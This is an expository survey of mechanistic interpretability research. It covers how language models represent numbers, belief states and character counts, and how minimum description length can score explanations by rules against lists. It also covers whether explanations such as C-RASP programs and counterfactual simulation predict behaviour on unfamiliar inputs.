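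A language model can benefit from a rule even if the rule only partly determines the answer. Suppose the model has narrowed an answer down to ten equally likely numbers, so its loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A heuristic that only distinguishes odd from even reduces this to ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Training can therefore add heuristics one at a time without finding a complete algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues observed this gradual accumulation in Pythia-6.9B, with no sign of a different method earlier in training. But a model with many tasks and limited space can benefit from reusing what it learns, as Llama does when it adds months.

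There is little evidence so far that bigger or more accurate models use cleaner rules. Nikankin and colleagues got similar results when they switched off heuristics in Llama3-70B and in smaller models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that Llama3.1-8B answered 98% of their sums correctly, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J, but the helix for the answer had less influence on its output. They suspect this is because its MLP layers work differently. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

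How short an explanation can be depends on how much of the network it has to cover. "GPT-J adds the two numbers" is very short, but it is wrong about 1,950 of the 10,000 sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried. Their helix describes a number with only nine quantities, but their formula for each neuron has 27 adjustable values, which makes about 124,000 for all 4,587 neurons. So the regular structure of the numbers doesn't make the whole mechanism short to describe. A table of the 10,000 sums would be far shorter, but it wouldn't explain how GPT-J gets its answers.

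The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest an explanation of intermediate length, with up to 100 entries for last digits, a set of rough estimates and a rule for combining them. The orbit model's force predictions may not compress even that much, because each new sample of solar systems seems to need its own formula.

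## Can features be predicted from the training data and the course of training?

Researchers can predict how many dimensions the activations of a small network trained on artificial data will occupy and what shapes the activations will form. So far, they can explain only a few shapes in language models trained on real text, mostly after someone has found them.

A theory that could predict features from the training data and the course of training would be the most ambitious type of generative account, because it would predict them before anyone looked inside the network. In an early case, Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks and found that the importance and sparsity of the features roughly determined which ones a network would store. But they had chosen the features themselves. A language model receives only tokens, so a theory also has to work out what its features will be.

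### What a good predictor has to keep track of

Suppose a hidden machine prints one letter per step. In state A it prints x 80% of the time and y 20% of the time, and in state B the reverse. After each letter, it switches state with a probability of 10%. Someone who sees only the letters can't know the state, but can keep a running probability that it is A. This starts at 50%. An x raises it to 80%, and the possible switch then lowers it to 74%. The chance that the next letter is x is therefore

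0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 ≈ 0.64

The probability of A is 84% after "xx", 43% after "xy" and 57% after "yx", so counting the letters isn't enough to predict it.

A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states. The best possible predictor needs nothing else from the past, because any two texts that lead to the same belief give each continuation the same probability. With two hidden states, one number specifies the belief, so all beliefs lie on a line. With three, they lie in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. In general, d states need d − 1 dimensions, because the probabilities add up to 1. Each text leads to one point, and the points for all possible texts often form a fractal. Anyone who knows the machine's probabilities can calculate this fractal without training a network.

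The theory predicts that the same pattern appears in a network's activations and that a linear map can recover it. A network could instead store the beliefs in a form that a linear map can't recover. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024) reported the predicted patterns in small transformers. The theory covers only what prediction requires, so a network that predicts orbits without learning the law of gravity doesn't contradict it.

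### Five hidden processes in 433 tokens

Much of the world consists of parts that change more or less independently. Two hidden switches, each on or off, have four joint states, so a belief about the pair takes three numbers. If the beliefs about the two switches are independent, two numbers are enough, because the probability that both are on is the product of the separate probabilities. A network could use a joint representation, which has room for every distribution over the combinations, or a factored representation, which keeps each part in its own subspace. As with the coloured shapes, the size of the joint representation grows exponentially with the number of parts, while the size of the factored one grows linearly.

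Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, prove that the factored version loses nothing if each part's state can be updated separately once the latest token is known. To see which version a transformer would learn, they built training data from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes produce one of three symbols each, and the other two produce one of four. Each combination of five symbols is one token, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. The transformer receives only each token's number, with no indication that the token combines five symbols.

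The belief about each process takes two dimensions, so the factored representation needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while the joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 120-dimensional activations. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the activations. This number fell during training and settled at 11. By the same measure, the factored representation should need 10 dimensions and the joint representation 135. The transformer was too small to hold the whole joint representation, but the results were similar in transformers with 480 dimensions, which could hold it. A linear map also recovered the predicted pattern for each of the five processes.

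Shai and colleagues tested whether the processes had separate subspaces by varying the symbols of one process at a time, holding the other four fixed, and counting the dimensions that the activations used. The five counts added up to 14, while the combined data used 12. The totals would have matched if the subspaces had been completely separate, so the subspaces overlapped slightly.

The separation begins before the first layer. Each token has a learned vector, and the 433 vectors use only about 12 dimensions, as expected if each process has one arrow per symbol and a token's vector is the sum of five arrows. Three symbols span two dimensions around their average and four span three, so three processes with three symbols and two with four give 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. The transformer has in effect learned the rule for coloured shapes, with 17 arrows in place of 432 entries. However, this rule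 can't give the vector for a token that never appears in training, because the token's number doesn't indicate which symbols it combines.

In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each one depended on the symbols of those before it. Their states were then correlated, but an observer could still update its belief about each process separately after seeing the token, and the transformer again learned a factored representation. Real data are full of dependencies, including hierarchies, and the theory covers many of them. Recurrent networks also came closer to the factored representation than to the joint one, although the match was less clean in wider networks.

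These experiments have two limits. First, in all five processes, each belief corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for the next symbol. The network has to work out those probabilities anyway, so the results show how it arranges them, but not that it tracks hidden states for any other purpose. Second, researchers have to know the processes in advance to vary one and hold the others fixed. Shai and colleagues say that finding such subspaces in an unfamiliar model will require new tools.

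### Factoring at the expense of accuracy

In the third experiment, Shai and colleagues randomly replaced some tokens with noise. Noise affects all five symbols at once, which links the beliefs about the processes. A factored representation of this data therefore loses information.

The two switches show how. Suppose that all four joint states are equally likely, and that a message reports both switches correctly 80% of the time and is otherwise random. The message says that both are on. The probability of seeing this message is 0.8 + 0.2 × ¼ = 0.85 if both are on, and 0.05 in each of the other three cases. The correct belief and its factored approximation are then:

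| | Both on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two separate beliefs, multiplied | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Each switch is on with probability 0.9 in both rows. But if the message was wrong about one switch, it was probably noise, so it may well be wrong about the other too. Separate beliefs about each switch leave out this link between the errors, so they make "both off" seem only a fifth as likely as it is.

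At every noise level, the transformers settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when the noise was weak, but when it was strong they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the information they had been missing. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, and describe the factored solution as an attractor.

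There may be a simpler explanation for the early stage. The separate beliefs account for most of what can be predicted about these data, and the links between them are smaller corrections. The network may learn the larger effect first even if training has no bias toward factored representations. Either way, the same data lead to different representations at different stages, so predicting a network's features requires knowing how far training has gone.

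Shai and colleagues think it plausible that large language models also factor their representations, because doing so would require far fewer dimensions. But nobody knows the hidden processes behind ordinary text, so researchers can't test a language model against precise predictions like the 10 and 242 dimensions in this experiment.

### Agents that react to each other

In a chain of processes, influence runs in only one direction, whereas in a conversation each person reacts to what the other has just said. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to two-way influence. Its agents are simple machines with hidden states, and each one's output is the other's input.

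They prove that if the beliefs about the agents start out independent, they can stay separate even though the agents keep influencing each other. This works because an observer who sees everything that passes between the agents knows exactly what each one is reacting to. Suppose the first agent has R hidden states, and the second has S hidden states and X possible actions. The numbers of dimensions are

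- joint: R × S × X − 1
- factored: R + S × X − 2

The second agent's latest action counts as part of its state because the first agent hasn't yet reacted to it. If all three numbers are 3, the joint representation needs 26 dimensions and the factored one needs 10.

Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers to predict what two such agents would do. A linear map from the activations recovered the belief about each agent, explaining at least 99.2% of the variance. When they replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, the model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new belief. Blending the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that the model had learned how predictions depend on beliefs rather than a separate response for each case. Shai and colleagues had only measured the activations, so this experiment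 adds evidence that a model uses its factored beliefs, although it didn't work for every process.

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any two streams of symbols can be described as two agents reacting to each other. Finding a two-agent description that fits some data is therefore no evidence that there were two agents. The description is useful only if it needs fewer dimensions than the alternatives.

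That advantage can disappear when the data are coarse-grained, that is, when they no longer distinguish some of the agents' outputs. An observer then doesn't know exactly what each agent reacted to, and this uncertainty can link the beliefs, much as noise did. A novel includes only some of what its characters say and do, so real text may often be closer to this harder case.

### Days on a circle and characters on a curve

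Some features in language models have the kinds of shapes these theories predict, though researchers found the shapes first. Engels and colleagues grouped related latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months in another. The number helix is a similar case. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday. A list with seven separate entries for the days would omit their order, which the models need for this task. But Engels and colleagues started from a list of SAE latents, which helped them find the rule.

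Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens of different lengths and doesn't include the count. It represents the count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. SAE latents divide this curve into stretches, with one active for short lines, another for slightly longer ones, and so on. Attention heads then twist the curve so that the model can compare the count with the line's width. The researchers confirmed parts of this account by intervening on the activations, and they found character sequences that disrupt the count.

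A curve is more useful here than a straight line because, on a suitable curve, a weighted sum of the coordinates can be highest at a count of 40. On a straight line, any such sum would rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same as the count grew. But neighbouring counts are hard to distinguish when the curve has only a few dimensions to bend in.

In a catalog, the curve appears as a family of latents with labels like "about 40 characters into the line". Even if all the labels are accurate, a reader has to notice that the latents form a sequence, and still won't know what the model does between two of them. One curve with a scale along it replaces the whole family. Shai and colleagues make a related point about belief states. Two points in a belief subspace lie close together because they lead to similar predictions, so they should stay close even in a network with more room. This conflicts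 with the idea behind SAEs that different concepts would be perpendicular if there were enough room.

Statistics of text can explain at least the circle of days. Nava and Wyart's work on hierarchies showed how word associations shape the arrows in word2vec, and a similar calculation works for a week. Suppose the inner product of two days' arrows depends only on how far apart the days are: 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. (These numbers are invented.) For any pattern that depends only on distance around a cycle, the main directions of variation come in pairs of the form

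cos(2πkn/7) and sin(2πkn/7)

where n is the number of the day and k is 1, 2 or 3. Each pair places the days on a circle. With the numbers above, the circle with k = 1, which has the days in their usual order, accounts for 70% of the variation among the days. The circles with k = 2 and k = 3 account for 24% and 6%.

This derivation uses nothing from inside a network, and it predicts a shape that researchers have found in several models. It doesn't predict which directions in activation space the circle will occupy, or whether the model will use the circle for anything. Real weeks are also less regular, because Saturday and Sunday have more in common than most neighbouring days.

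The curve for character counts needs a different explanation, because no words stand for the counts. The count is more like a hidden state that helps to predict the next line break. But the simplest belief-state theory doesn't predict the curve either. A reader who knows the count exactly is certain of the state, so each count should have its own corner of a simplex, and 100 possible counts would need 99 dimensions. The model represents them in far fewer, which blurs them somewhat. A theory that predicted this would have to include both how useful the count is and the fact that using a dimension for counts leaves fewer for other features.

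### Neurons that sprout offshoots

Even a complete theory of the shapes would leave open which neurons produce them. Cammarata proposes that neurons get their functions through recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one function and, during training, adds others related to those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these functions were unrelated.

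Superposition offers a different explanation for such neurons. If a network combines features mainly because they rarely occur together, a neuron's jobs should be a more or less arbitrary mixture, whereas recursive generalization predicts that each new job will be related to an earlier one. Following a neuron through training can distinguish the two explanations.

Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, an image network that supplied many of the early examples of neurons with several meanings. Researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. The smaller ones had more general neurons, such as one for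 many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, the last layers were again hard to interpret, but even the least understandable neurons seemed to have spread from one meaning to neighbouring ones.

Cammarata has also reconsidered two famous examples of superposition. One is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape found in both. In the other, a car feature appeared to spread across several dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped discover this circuit in 2019, now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit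 of this kind.

The retraining results are a problem for predicting neurons from data alone. The old and new versions of InceptionV1 had the same size and the same training images, but only one had an understandable last layer. The theory therefore has to include architecture, as it did for the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

The results don't refute the toy models of superposition. The features in those models were independent by design, so a network that ran out of room had no related features to merge. Photographs contain many related things, so a small network can save space by treating all cars alike. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests another way to reconcile the results with the toy models. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running activation called the residual stream. Linsefors expects networks near full capacity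 to compress features there, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and correcting the errors would probably take too many resources. Linsefors also notes that parameter decomposition found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If this view is correct, we may still need a dictionary for directions in the residual stream even where we don't need one for neurons.

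### How many neurons have one main job?

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have a single main job, though these often have minor related jobs as well. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. Cammarata also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

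These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying on them too much. They depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Automated tools can also count too many jobs. One tool gave the Titanic neuron unrelated jobs because it used only earlier words, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

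Other studies support parts of this account but don't test the 90% figure. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment, whereas Cammarata's estimate covers everything a neuron does. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, reached a similar result for another Qwen model but describe some of its neurons as "genuinely polysemantic". inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim in late November 2026.

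Several researchers doubt that the essay changes much. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University says it is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that it gives the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers so far understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall outlook. Cammarata concedes that the work is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

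Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A label for a neuron explains little about a computation that uses hundreds of thousands of neurons at once. Recursive generalization could help explain such a computation if it made neurons predictable, so that researchers didn't have to study each one separately.

So far, though, the theory mostly explains neurons after the fact. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a role involving tornadoes. That role could have grown from the shared ending "-ado" or from Colorado's weather, but an imaginative reader could find a similar link between almost any two topics. A stricter test would have people or AI models look at neurons from halfway through training and choose each one's next offshoot from a list that also included other neurons' later offshoots. If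 they chose correctly much more often than chance, the theory would have predicted something about a network's features before those features appeared.

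## How can an explanation by rules be scored against a list?

One way to compare them is to count the bits needed to write down each explanation, add the bits needed to correct its errors, and prefer the smaller total. Rules usually take fewer bits to write down than a list, but they may need more correction, because a list can be exactly right.

Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits it to Rissanen's work of 1978 and writes the total as

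L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

where D is the data and M is the explanation. L(M) is the length of the explanation, and L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to recover the data from it. If the explanation gives the right answer a probability p, the correction costs −log₂ p bits. That is nothing when p is 1, one bit when p is ½ and about 6.6 bits when p is 1 in 100. Language models train on the same penalty in different units.

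The main reason to prefer short explanations is that there are few of them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2ᵏ predictors have a description of k bits or fewer. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, at most 2¹⁰⁰ have an exact description of 100 bits or fewer, so if we find such a description, it is very unlikely to fit by accident.

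### Ten thousand combinations

Suppose a network represents objects with four attributes, each with ten possible values. There are 10,000 combinations, and describing the activation for each takes 100 bits, so the full list takes 1,000,000 bits. Describing the 40 values separately takes 4,000 bits. If the rule for combining them takes another 1,000, the explanation by rules takes 5,000 bits in total.

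If the rule is wrong about some combinations, each exception needs a 100-bit correction and a 14-bit address, since 13 bits can distinguish only 8,192 combinations. With n exceptions, the total is 5,000 + 114n bits.

| Exceptions | Rule, values and exceptions (bits) | Full list (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 16,400 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 119,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 8,728 | 999,992 | 1,000,000 |
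| 8,729 | 1,000,106 | 1,000,000 |

The list takes fewer bits than the rule only when there are at least 8,729 exceptions, which means the rule is wrong for 87% of the combinations. This is a weakness of the measure, because a rule with 8,000 exceptions still saves 83,000 bits. Such a rule is wrong four times out of five, so nobody should rely on it for a combination that hasn't been checked.

The rule does even better if its errors are small. If each correction takes only 20 bits, we could correct all 10,000 combinations, without any addresses, for a total of 205,000 bits. A rule can therefore be worth stating even if it is never exactly right. For small sets, though, the list can be shorter. The list for the nine coloured shapes takes 900 bits, while six values and the same 1,000-bit rule take 1,600.

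### How wide should a dictionary be?

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this measure to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who has the SAE's dictionary and can tolerate a certain error. For each activation, one sends the active latents and their strengths. If L₀ latents out of D are active, and each strength takes B bits, the message takes at most about

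L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

One published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. Each active latent takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so the message takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 1,999 bits. *Interpretability as Compression* gives a total of 13,993 bits for this case because it multiplies by 7 where its formula adds 7. When a reader questioned the figure in the comments on a forum version, one of the authors replied that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE needs. The paper also acknowledges that the comparison is slightly unfair, since the SAE captures only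 93% of the variance and the other two methods lose nothing.

These figures leave out the dictionary because the sender transmits it only once. At 7 bits per number, GPT-2's dictionary would take about 134 million bits, and the shorter messages would save that many bits after about 34,000 tokens. A dictionary that copies the data never saves bits overall, because every new activation needs a new entry, which takes as many bits as sending the activation directly.

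Ayonrinde and colleagues then trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest descriptions, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower SAEs had latents for small fragments, while the latents of wider ones resembled whole digits from the training images.

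Description length also gives a criterion for when a pair deserves its own latent. If a latent is active a fraction p of the time, reporting whether it is active takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Suppose "red" and "circle" are each present 10% of the time. Two separate latents take 2 × H(0.1) = 0.94 bits. We could instead use three latents, for red circles, other red things and other circles. If red and circle are independent, the three latents take 0.95 bits, so the two separate latents are better. If half of all red things are circles, the three latents take only 0.86 bits, so they are better. Counting active latents instead of bits would favour the three latents in both cases.

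Hierarchies also score better on this measure, but only slightly when the concepts are rare. Suppose 10% of inputs are animals and half of those are birds. An SAE with one latent for birds and another for all other animals needs 0.573 bits per input. Reporting whether the input is an animal and, only if it is, whether it is a bird takes 0.569 bits.

In addition to a short code, Ayonrinde and colleagues require independent additivity, which means that a person can understand a set of latents by understanding each one separately. Ordinary SAEs and trees of latents can meet this condition, but decoders in which latents interact generally can't. A rule for binding or for pairs of features may therefore fail to meet it even if the rule shortens the description.

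### When the parts must agree with the whole

Before counting bits, researchers have to decide whether the bits should describe a network's answers or how it computes them. The Clock and Pizza networks both add modulo 59, so their answers have the same shortest description, even though the networks compute them differently. Bushnaq and colleagues want to shorten the description of the computation, but they say the field still has no general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

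Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a framework based on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. They treat a network as a wiring diagram together with the function that each part computes. In their framework, explaining each part and combining those explanations according to the diagram must give the same result as explaining what the whole network does.

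This rules out two mistakes. One is treating the Clock and the Pizza as the same because only their behaviour was compared. The other is labelling a part "deception detector" based only on structure, without checking what the part does.

Gauderis and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into the two terms of the earlier formula: complexity, which is the explanation's length, and faithfulness, which depends on how many bits it would take to correct the explanation. Because researchers have complete access to the network, they don't need to trade one term against the other as they would with noisy data. They can set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it.

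This excludes the rule that was wrong four times out of five unless enough of its errors are corrected. If exceptions are limited to 1% of combinations, the 5,000-bit account qualifies with 100 exceptions. With 8,000 exceptions, it must include corrections for at least 7,900 of them to qualify.

The error limit applies to each part as well as to the whole. "A mathematical function" is a short, true explanation of any part, but nobody could rebuild the part from it. If people could rebuild every part exactly, they could rebuild the network, but small errors within the limit may add up across many parts.

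For example, a small classifier takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram counts as 16.

| Description of the classifier | Weights | Boxes and wires | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour paths that share a step | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour paths | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

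The classifier is linear, so we could shorten the description further, to a total of 1,136 bits, by merging the two steps of the animal path into one. The outputs would be the same, but the description would omit a step that the classifier takes. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether we want to explain the outputs or the steps.

Gauderis and colleagues add a second kind of complexity, the number of bits needed to relate the parts to concepts that people already have. A shorter description is better overall only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to this second count. Separating the colour path meets this condition because it saves 80 bits and makes nothing harder to understand.

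They also prove that every shortening passes if the code always gives shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier to understand. This is true almost by definition, but such a code is hard to find. They suggest favouring sparsity, few dimensions and hierarchy, which they expect people to find easier, but they don't test this on people. The proof holds even if a capable network works in ways that people can't understand, in which case the search for a shorter description in such a code should fail.

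### Other virtues

Accuracy and length may not settle every dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite a case where researchers had two explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. They draw on the philosophy of science for a longer list of virtues, including these:

| Virtue | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the data it was fitted to |
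| Precision | How much the explanation rules out |
| Unification | How far it connects separate observations |
| Simplicity | How few entities it has, how few bits it takes, or how short a program could produce it |
| Fruitfulness | How well it predicts data that weren't available when someone devised it |
| Hard to vary | Whether small changes would make it worse |
| Lawfulness | Whether it appeals to general laws |

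They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. They also require every explanation to be falsifiable and to describe causes step by step.

Lists score badly on unification, which can be defined in terms of probability. Suppose two latents are each active half the time, and an explanation implies that they are always active together. Encoding their activity separately takes two bits, one for each latent, but encoding it together takes only one. The explanation therefore scores one bit for connecting them, while a list that describes the latents independently scores zero.

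Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves its log accuracy minus its complexity. If we measure both in bits, this means no small edit lowers the total description length. But changing an entry in a correct list usually raises the total too, so this definition doesn't clearly favour rules over lists.

Some virtues of an explanation are easy to achieve without understanding the network. For example, a complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input is accurate, precise and falsifiable, but it is extremely long and treats every input separately.

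Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate both SAEs and circuits poor on unification and lawfulness, though these ratings are their own judgements. They compare cataloging features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact, but they accept that sciences often begin with catalogs. Ayonrinde also co-wrote both compression papers discussed above, so the three papers are not independent support for valuing short explanations.

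### Language, readers and computing time

Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that produces it. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) points out that this length depends on the programming language. The lengths given by the best languages differ by at most a constant, which matters little for very long strings but can determine which of two descriptions is shorter when their lengths are close.

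With the nine coloured shapes, the list takes 900 bits and the six values take 600. If the language has a built-in command for adding arrows, the rule might take only 50 bits, so the rule and values together take 650 bits, fewer than the list. If the rule takes 1,000 bits, the list is shorter. The large example is less sensitive to the choice of code, but the number of exceptions at which the list becomes shorter still changes. Instead of giving each exception an address, we could mark all 10,000 combinations as regular or exceptional, at one bit each. The list would then be shorter from 9,851 exceptions instead of 8,729. Anyone who reports a description length should also report the code used to calculate it.

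A short description can also be unreadable. A compressed file contains the same text as the original in fewer bits, but people can't read it until a program expands it. Independent additivity and the second kind of complexity are both attempts to deal with this problem.

Compact rules can also take a lot of work to apply. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding that move may require an enormous search. The program that trained a network is an extreme case. Given the same data and the same random starting numbers, it can in principle reproduce every weight exactly. For a network trained on modular addition, the program would be far shorter than the weights and would leave no errors. It is in a sense a perfect generative account, but running it again would only produce a second copy of the network, which would still need to be explained.

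Kolmogorov's measure allows this because it ignores computing time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes to measure only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. A pseudorandom number generator, for example, is a short program, but its output would count as unpredictable for an observer without the computing power to work out how it was made. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that what counts as interpretable may likewise depend on the observer's computing power. A person working with a pencil could then reasonably prefer a different explanation of the same network than an AI system that checks millions of cases.

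## Do explanations hold on inputs unlike those they were built from?

Some do, but how well an explanation fits familiar inputs is a poor guide to whether it will hold on new ones. Researchers have used short programs to predict which tasks small transformers will still do correctly on longer inputs, and variables inside a language model to predict whether its answers to unfamiliar prompts are right. But some simplified versions of a network matched it on familiar inputs and failed to match it on new ones. Probes built from the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have also usually done worse on new data than plain linear probes.

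An input is out of distribution if it is unlike those used to build and test the network or its explanation. A network may handle a new kind of input well even though its explanation predicts that it will fail.

### Programs that count

C-RASP is a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. At each position in a text, a program can check which letter is there, count the positions so far that meet some condition, add, subtract or compare counts, and combine yes-or-no answers. For example, one program can detect "ab" in texts of any length by marking every b directly after an a, counting the marks, and answering yes if there is at least one.

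Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, use an extended version of the C-RASP language to predict when a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones. They prove a guarantee for an idealised learner that considers all the transformers that are right on every input up to length n/2 and picks one that is nearly the simplest by a certain measure. If the task has a C-RASP program and n is large enough, the chosen transformer will also be right on every input up to length n. This is because only finitely many algorithms are that simple, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length.

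Some easily stated tasks have no such program. Suppose one person has the first 1,000 letters of a text made of a's and b's, and another has the next 1,000. To find out whether the whole text has more a's than b's, the first person only has to pass on a count between 0 and 1,000, which takes 10 bits. The first person may have to pass on all 1,000 letters, or 1,000 bits, to find out whether the two halves are identical. Huang and colleagues prove that tasks with a program need only short messages, which grow with the logarithm of the text's length. No program can therefore copy arbitrary text or add numbers of any length.

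The network can copy a string with no repeated letters by looking up its last copied letter in the original and outputting the letter that follows. This method fails on "abac", where a is followed once by b and once by c.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 simple formal languages, each a set of strings defined by a pattern. They found programs for 13 of these and proved that the other four have none. They trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs for the 13 languages with programs and failed for the other four. One of those four requires only that the last letter other than e be b. Results on eight further tasks, including copying and addition, also matched the theory.

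Predicting success for every language would have been right for 13 of the 17, so the four correctly predicted failures are more impressive. An older kind of network, the LSTM, does well on all 17, so those four aren't simply the hardest languages. The test is weaker because Huang and colleagues chose the training settings partly by performance on lengths of up to 100, which gave the transformers some help beyond their training range.

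The theory has held up fairly well. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of. But it reports that, for C-RASP in general, nobody can compute how long the training inputs must be before the guarantee applies. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers can in principle express all the tasks in the original tests, so the theory predicts something narrower than what they can compute.

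This generative account makes predictions before the network exists, but it needs an exact definition of the task, which nobody has for most of what people ask language models to do.

### Checking for the usual mechanism

Another approach takes a mechanism researchers have already found in a language model and checks whether the model uses it on a new prompt. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights.

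One task uses sentences like "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Ann". A simple algorithm for this has an intermediate variable that records whether the name to repeat came first or second. To find this variable, the researchers searched the model for directions where swapping the contents between two familiar prompts changed the answer as it would in the algorithm.

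They copied the contents of those directions from a new prompt into several prompts that the model had already answered correctly. If the variable's value is "first", the model should now give the first name in each of these prompts. The more reliably it does so, the higher the estimated probability that the model's answer to the new prompt is right. They call this counterfactual simulation.

They compared it with the model's own confidence and with a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the prompt's last token. Each score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For confidence, the table gives the best score from four versions.

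| Task | What changed | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | Currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing a name | Language of the names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
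| Following an instruction | Wording | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts tested. Tests on familiar prompts would not have revealed this advantage, because the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907 when the price questions used the usual format.

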